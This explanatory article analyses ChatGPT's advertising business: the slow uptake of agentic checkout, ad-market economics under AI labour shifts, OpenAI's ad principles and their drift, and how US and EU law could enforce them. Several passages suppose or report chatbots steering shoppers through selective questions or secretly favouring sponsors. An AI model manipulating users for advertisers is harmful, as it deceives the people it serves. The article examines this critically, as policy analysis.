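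Few merchants had joined. Shopify, which provides online shops for millions of businesses, was one of OpenAI's main partners. Its president said in early March that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* gives a figure closer to 30, which Shopify had confirmed a month earlier.

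Leigh McKenzie of Semrush, a marketing software company, gave Search Engine Land two reasons for the slow start. Keeping information accurate across tens of millions of products is very hard, and shoppers prefer payment services they already trust. Better models alone won't fix either problem, so agents may take over shopping more slowly than their abilities would suggest. Search Engine Land, which Semrush owns, also said that if shoppers pay elsewhere, OpenAI may depend more on ads shown while they look for products.

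So far, agents have done little damage to advertising in ChatGPT. Commissions on purchases, which might have replaced advertising income, ran into trouble first.

### Where the money would go if agents did the shopping

Companies would still want to win customers if agents did the buying. Suppose a desk company makes $100 on each desk before marketing costs. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, the company can pay $4 a click, or $80 a sale, and still make $20. It could instead pay an $80 commission to the agent's maker, which would earn the same amount without showing an ad.

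But the company might no longer make $100 on each desk. Sellers can charge well above their costs partly because shoppers don't have time to compare every product. An agent that compared them all in seconds would force sellers to cut prices, which would leave less money for ads or commissions. An AI company that relied on commissions would therefore earn less if its agent searched too well, so it would have a reason to limit the search.

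Advertisers could also pay to influence the conversation in which a person decides what to buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Salvi et al., 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 participants chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books had a sponsored place in search results. Salvi and colleagues also checked whether people would rather keep their book or take a dollar, and found no significant evidence that those the chatbot had persuaded valued their books less. But a bad mortgage would do far more harm than a cheap e-book that the buyer didn't want.

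*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* uses simulated shoppers to study a subtler method, in which an agent steers people through the questions it asks. An agent with a sponsor could steer a desk buyer without saying anything false about the desks, by asking about wood finishes, where the sponsor's desks do well, and never mentioning how much weight a desk can hold.

Some advertising influences people before they turn to an agent. Someone who tells an agent to book a week in Lisbon has already chosen Lisbon, perhaps because of an ad. Agents therefore threaten ads that help people choose between similar products, such as staplers, more than ads that make them want something new.

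### Who would have money to spend

Advertisers also need customers who can afford to buy. In 2009, during a severe recession, American advertising spending fell by about 12%, according to the research firm Kantar Media, while consumer spending fell by less than 2%. Companies cut advertising quickly when they expect sales to fall. But that recession hurt profits as well as wages, whereas AI that replaced workers could raise the profits of many companies that buy ads.

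The effect would depend on who received the income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income. Half goes to workers, who spend 90% of it, and half to the owners of businesses and other property, who spend 30%. Consumer spending is then 60 units. If companies spend one-sixtieth of that on ads, advertising comes to 1 unit, or 1% of income, which is close to its actual share of world output. The table keeps those proportions fixed and changes only the income.

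| Case | Total income | Wages | Owners' income | Consumer spending | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 1 |
| Widely shared gains | 200 | 100 | 100 | 120 | 2 |
| Concentrated gains | 200 | 25 | 175 | 75 | 1.25 |
| Workers replaced before much growth | 110 | 25 | 85 | 48 | 0.8 |

If the gains are widely shared, the advertising market doubles. The gains wouldn't have to come as wages, since people can spend government payments or dividends just as easily.

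If the gains are concentrated, wages halve but advertising still grows by a quarter, because owners' income rises enormously and they spend 30% of the increase. If they spent only 10%, consumer spending would fall to 50 and advertising to about 0.83. Advertising would also shrink if companies replaced workers before the economy had grown much, which is the danger in a sudden transformation.

OpenAI could still reach $100 billion in a smaller market. If world advertising fell by a fifth from its 2025 level, OpenAI would need about 11% of it, a smaller share than Meta has now.

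The bigger problem would be that the people who see ChatGPT's ads would have less to spend. Many of the people with the most money already use its ad-free plans, and those who had lost their jobs could buy little.

### Whether both forecasts can come true

OpenAI's advertising forecast fits best with the gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In 2030 most people would still earn money, choose what to buy and see ads, and OpenAI could meet its forecast while earning less per user than Meta does today. Faster change could also fit the forecast if the gains were widely shared and people still made many of their own choices.

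Advertising fits poorly with an economy in which AI suddenly replaces human labour. The people who saw the ads would have less to spend, and a company that could sell that much AI labour would probably have better uses for its compute than serving ads.

OpenAI could still treat ads as a temporary source of income and give them up once AI earned more in other ways. The forecast is for $191.5 billion in ad revenue over the five years, but only $13.5 billion comes by the end of 2027, and 80% comes in 2029 and 2030. The Daily Upside cites a CNBC report that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. If the forecast came true, ads would cover almost a third of that. This would help a company that expected AI to transform the economy in the early 2030s, but do little for one that expected it in 2027 or 2028.

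The forecast may also cover only one of the futures that OpenAI's leaders think possible. If they put the chance of sudden change at 30%, they could honestly give investors a plan for the other 70%. The mismatch is therefore a reason to doubt that both predictions will come true, but only weak evidence that the leaders don't believe what they say about AI.

That doubt is moderately well founded if job losses are sudden. Total wages are so much larger than ad spending that better data would hardly change the comparison. But no economy has yet lost a large share of its wages while profits boomed, so the effect on ad spending is largely guesswork. Advertising could stay healthy even after sudden job losses if the government quickly replaced people's lost income. The case that AI agents will make ads worthless is weaker, because experiments so far suggest that advertisers can influence agents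 too.

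## Whether promises about advertising can be enforced

OpenAI published five advertising principles on January 16, 2026, about three weeks before the first ads appeared. If ads bring in a third of its revenue, as its forecasts for 2030 imply, the company will have much more to gain from bending those principles.

eWeek's *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It 'Last Resort'* (2024) reported that Altman called ads a "last resort" in a 2024 talk at Harvard. He was describing a preference, not making a promise. According to MediaPost, Simo later said that many things had changed, including OpenAI's wish to offer more intelligence to people who don't pay. OpenAI therefore changed its position without breaking a promise, and it could do the same with parts of the five principles.

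### What the principles rule out

The first principle, mission alignment, is that OpenAI always pursues advertising in support of its mission and wider access to AI. This rules out almost nothing, because any profitable ad can help pay for someone's free use. Outsiders can't check it either, since they don't know how much ad money goes to the free tier. A promise to spend half the ad money on the free tier would be easier to check. At the pre-holiday run rate, that would be $1 billion a year, or about 83 cents per weekly user.

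The promise of answer independence is more specific. Simo's January announcement reads, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," and adds that ads are always separate and clearly labelled. OpenAI would therefore break its promise if it sold mentions in answers or favoured companies that advertise. Simo also promises answers based on what is most helpful. Read strictly, that would forbid answers from gradually drifting towards shopping, but OpenAI decides what counts as helpful. Anyone can check whether ads are labelled, but detecting their influence on answers takes thousands of controlled conversations, and even then an outsider could rarely prove the cause.

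Under its third principle, conversation privacy, OpenAI promises to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data. It can still use a conversation to choose an ad and charge the advertiser for showing it. Battelle paraphrased this as a promise not to sell people's data but to "lease it in aggregate and target you personally". Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks. If OpenAI started sending transcripts to its more than 100,000 advertisers, any of them could expose it, so a crude breach would be hard to hide.

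But an advertiser can learn something private from a click. If a law firm tells OpenAI that its ad suits conversations about divorce, someone who clicks the ad has probably been discussing divorce with ChatGPT. If they then fill in the firm's contact form, the firm also learns their name. The computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova showed in 2010 that Facebook advertisers could work out private facts about one person by aiming ads so narrowly that only that person qualified. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised guardrails against narrow targeting but gave no minimum audience size.

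Under OpenAI's promise of "choice and control", users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI also says it will always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan, but it sets no limit on the price. It could double the price of Plus, or halve the messages it gives to free users who opt out, and still keep its promise. David Fewer points out in *Advertising Will Change AI* (2026), on the website of the Canadian technology-law clinic CIPPIC, that Go subscribers have no opt-out. Even with personalisation off, the system can still use the current conversation to choose ads. Users can see whether the settings exist, but not whether OpenAI has deleted their data everywhere.

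The last principle, long-term value, includes the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The wording rules out designing ChatGPT to maximise minutes, but it allows targets for messages, ad clicks or daily users, such as the 5% increase in daily users that OpenAI sought in late 2025. Researchers can measure how long people use ChatGPT, but they would need internal records to learn what OpenAI's managers are trying to increase.

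Fewer objects that the principles are in the present tense and commit OpenAI to nothing in the future. That is true of most of the wording. But besides the promise of an ad-free option, the launch announcement lists what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. The promise about time spent is not on that list. The announcement keeps the heading "Long-term value" but describes the benefits of relevant ads under it. OpenAI also left out time spent when it restated its principles in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) and again on August 31. It has not withdrawn the promise, but it seems less eager to repeat it.

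### How the ads have changed

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| January 16 | OpenAI planned to put ads below answers and match them to the current conversation |
| February 9 | Ads began below answers, and the system also used past chats and past responses to ads |
| May 5 | OpenAI announced payment by the click and tools for tracking purchases |
| August | OpenAI had added location targeting and custom audiences |
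| September 16 | OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents |
| October and November | Ads appeared during image generation, and advertisers could buy space through Magnite and PubMatic |

None of these changes clearly broke one of the five principles. In January OpenAI said it would match ads to the current conversation "to start". By the launch 24 days later, it had added past chats. In August it said the system might use a person's broader ChatGPT experience, depending on their country and settings. OpenAI kept the conversations private from advertisers while using more of them to choose ads.

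Custom audiences let an advertiser target people it already knows, such as former customers. On most ad platforms, the advertiser uploads a list of scrambled email addresses and the platform looks for matching accounts. The data goes from the advertiser to the platform, so this need not reveal anyone's conversations. But a user may now see an ad partly because of something they bought elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's example at launch was a simple match between recipes and groceries.

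The ads also no longer appear only below an answer. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the new format as clearly labelled and separate from the image the user asked for. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the format appeared to be live by November 10. OpenAI still chooses and places every ad, even after its deals with Magnite and PubMatic, as *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains.

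Sponsored Agents make it harder to keep answers separate from advertising, because a business pays for an agent that answers questions inside ChatGPT. OpenAI labels the agent, but people may not remember which agent told them what. Asad Awan of OpenAI has said that the company wants its ads to become "very native", meaning that they fit closely with how people use ChatGPT (AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*). The more closely the ads fit, the more people have to rely on labels to distinguish them from ChatGPT's own answers.

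The promise OpenAI came closest to breaking was outside the five principles. In January and February it said that, during the test, ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. Yet the ads SE Ranking recorded included some on healthcare, news and politics. SE Ranking studied commercial queries, so many of the healthcare prompts may have been about buying things like vitamins. OpenAI could also reply that the test was over, or that its system hadn't classified those chats as sensitive. In January, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights had asked how a language model could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions.

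OpenAI's wording has since become looser. In October it said its safeguards helped keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", but it did not name health. The same announcement cited WeightWatchers as a success story. An ad for a diet programme could appear beside a request for recipes, but it would also suit a conversation about someone's weight, which many people would consider a health matter.

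OpenAI's promise about children also has a gap. The company tells advertisers that it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. But it has extended ads to some people who use ChatGPT without logging in, and they have no account from which it could judge their age.

### Trust measures without figures

In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low dismissal rates for ads. At the end of August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". Neither announcement gives a figure or explains what OpenAI measured. According to Noble Studios, a marketing agency, an OpenAI executive said at an advertising festival in June that people were dismissing ads half as often as at launch, and OpenAI said ads had not measurably changed how people used the app.

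A fall by half could mean from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. People may also have found the ads more relevant or stopped bothering to close them. The measured level of trust can stay steady even when some users lose trust, because those users may leave. If 90 of 100 users trust ChatGPT and half of the other ten leave, trust among those who remain rises to about 95%, although nobody has come to trust it more. To rule this out, OpenAI could publish results from a randomly chosen group that never sees ads, counting the people who leave as well as those who stay.

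### What could bind a company

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when breaking it would cost more than it brings in. Suppose OpenAI could raise its ad revenue by 10% by quietly favouring advertisers in its answers. At an annual run rate of $2 billion, that would bring in $200 million a year. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of being caught each year and would then lose $1 billion in fines and customers, the expected cost would be only $100 million a year. An audit that raised the chance to 50% would raise the expected cost to $500 million, enough to deter it. But if ad revenue reached the $100 billion that OpenAI forecasts for 2030, the same 10% increase would be worth $10 billion, and a $1 billion loss would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

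Contracts give ordinary users little protection. A promise in a blog post is usually not part of the contract, and companies can normally change their terms after giving notice. OpenAI's American terms have also required individual arbitration for most disputes, which makes it hard for users to sue together over small losses. A large business, however, can negotiate a clause that bans ads or restricts the use of its data, and can sue if OpenAI breaks it.

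OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders, not users, can sue to enforce that duty, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares, which is worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. In a listed company like Anthropic, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. Neither company's mission mentions ads, so a judge would probably let the directors decide whether to run them. A company that wanted to bind itself could put a ban on ads in its charter, which is harder to change than a blog post because the directors would need a shareholder vote to remove the ban.

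Outside auditors could check whether an assistant's answers favor advertisers, which users can't see for themselves. OpenAI is planning pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, which measure ads for marketers, but the pilots won't test for this. They will assess whether ads appear beside suitable conversations. Integral Ad Science plans to test OpenAI's safeguards in a range of scenarios without exposing users' real conversations, and an auditor could test answers in much the same way.

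Competition works best against practices people notice. Someone annoyed by ads can switch to Claude, or to Gemini for as long as Google keeps ads out of its app. But switching gets harder once an assistant has years of their history.

### American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choices. "Ads do not influence the answers" is a specific factual claim, so the FTC would have a strong case if it could prove the claim false. It would have more trouble with the promise to put trust ahead of revenue, which courts could dismiss as too vague to mislead anyone. The FTC also treats an ad as deceptive if it looks like independent content, so an unlabelled paid mention in an answer would probably break the law even if OpenAI had promised nothing.

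The same law does much less to stop a company from openly changing its policy. If OpenAI announced that it would sell labelled mentions inside answers, its old principle would no longer mislead anyone about new answers. The law better protects information that users have already shared. In a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, the FTC treated it as unfair to apply a weaker privacy policy to data collected under a stricter one. OpenAI would therefore take a bigger legal risk by selling old conversations than by adding a new kind of ad.

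Facebook's record shows how slowly a company's promises can be enforced. Facebook once let users vote on policy changes, as Hitzig recalled in her resignation essay (reprinted by DT Next), but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part. In the last vote, in 2012, fewer than 700,000 of about a billion did. Most of them voted to keep the system, but Facebook abolished it. The FTC had accused the company in 2011 of deceiving users about privacy, and Facebook settled without a fine. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

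State attorneys general can also sue under their own states' consumer laws, which often allow penalties for a first offence. Eight states showed they were willing to do this when they sued OpenAI in October.

### European law and Meta's chats

European rules depend less on what a company has promised. The EU bans companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. A court could plausibly apply this ban to an assistant that recommends products. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can object at any time to the use of their data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. Companies generally need a person's explicit consent to use information about their health or religion for ads.

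The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms to label each ad, say who paid for it and explain the main reasons a user is seeing it. Platforms may not target ads by using sensitive data to profile people, or by profiling users they know to be minors. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't fit the law's definition of a platform very well, because a platform spreads its users' content to the public.

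ChatGPT's search feature fits another part of the law better. Search engines that the European Commission designates as very large must pay for yearly independent audits and keep a public archive of their ads that shows who paid for each ad and whom it targeted. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT search in 2025. Designation would give outsiders more to examine than any of OpenAI's five principles. It still might not reveal whether ads affect the answers, since the audits cover the company's legal duties and not its own promises.

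Meta's use of AI chats shows that the law can make a difference. Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on its other apps, so someone who chats about hiking may see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for ads. Users could not opt out of the change as a whole. Meta did not apply it in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, where privacy law is stricter. No regulator had specifically banned the practice in those places, so Meta may introduce it there later if it finds a version it considers legal.

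### Bills and inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they handle chatbots that act as companions, including the risks to children and how the companies make money from engagement. In 2026 Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot ads to minors, as Ji and colleagues note.

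Other proposals deal with nearby problems:

- The SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal safety and privacy rules for children's use of chatbots (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)).
- A July bill would bar chatbot companies from offering minors features that encourage compulsive use or emotional dependence, according to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026).
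- Ofonagoro (2026), in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, describes a proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems.
- A Senate measure from September would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

State legislators introduced nearly 100 more chatbot bills in 2026, by the count in the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

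The federal proposals would do little to protect adults from biased answers. The July bill comes closest to turning OpenAI's promise about time spent into law, but it would cover only minors, who are already not supposed to see the company's ads. A ban on selling health data would not by itself stop OpenAI from using that data to choose ads, because it can do so without selling the data.

Fewer proposes rules aimed directly at assistants. He wants to ban undisclosed commercial influence over answers, by analogy with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic for commercial reasons. He would require companies to keep the ad system technically separate from the answering model and let independent auditors confirm the separation. Ads could use the current conversation, but profiling would be off unless the user turned it on. OpenAI says it already keeps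 the two systems separate, so that rule might require little change. The limit on profiling would be a bigger burden, because it would leave OpenAI with less data for the ads it now sells.

### Whether Anthropic's pledge is stronger

Anthropic announced in a blog post, as OpenAI did with its principles, that Claude would stay free of ads, but left itself room to change its mind. If Anthropic secretly took money from sellers while calling Claude ad-free, the FTC could accuse it of deception, especially since it made that claim in Super Bowl commercials. If it announced ads in advance, users would probably have no legal claim beyond whatever refund their subscription terms allow.

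Anthropic's pledge is still harder to break quietly. A single sponsored message in Claude would be an obvious breach, and any user could post a screenshot of it, whereas OpenAI can introduce new ad formats and use more data without contradicting itself. But if Claude secretly favoured a company that had paid Anthropic, an outsider would find that as hard to prove as similar favouritism by OpenAI's assistant.

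Anthropic also has less reason to break its promise while ads would add little to its revenue. That could change if its business customers left or it gained hundreds of millions of free users. Since its shares began trading in November 2026, it has also had public shareholders, who may ask why it is turning down ad revenue.
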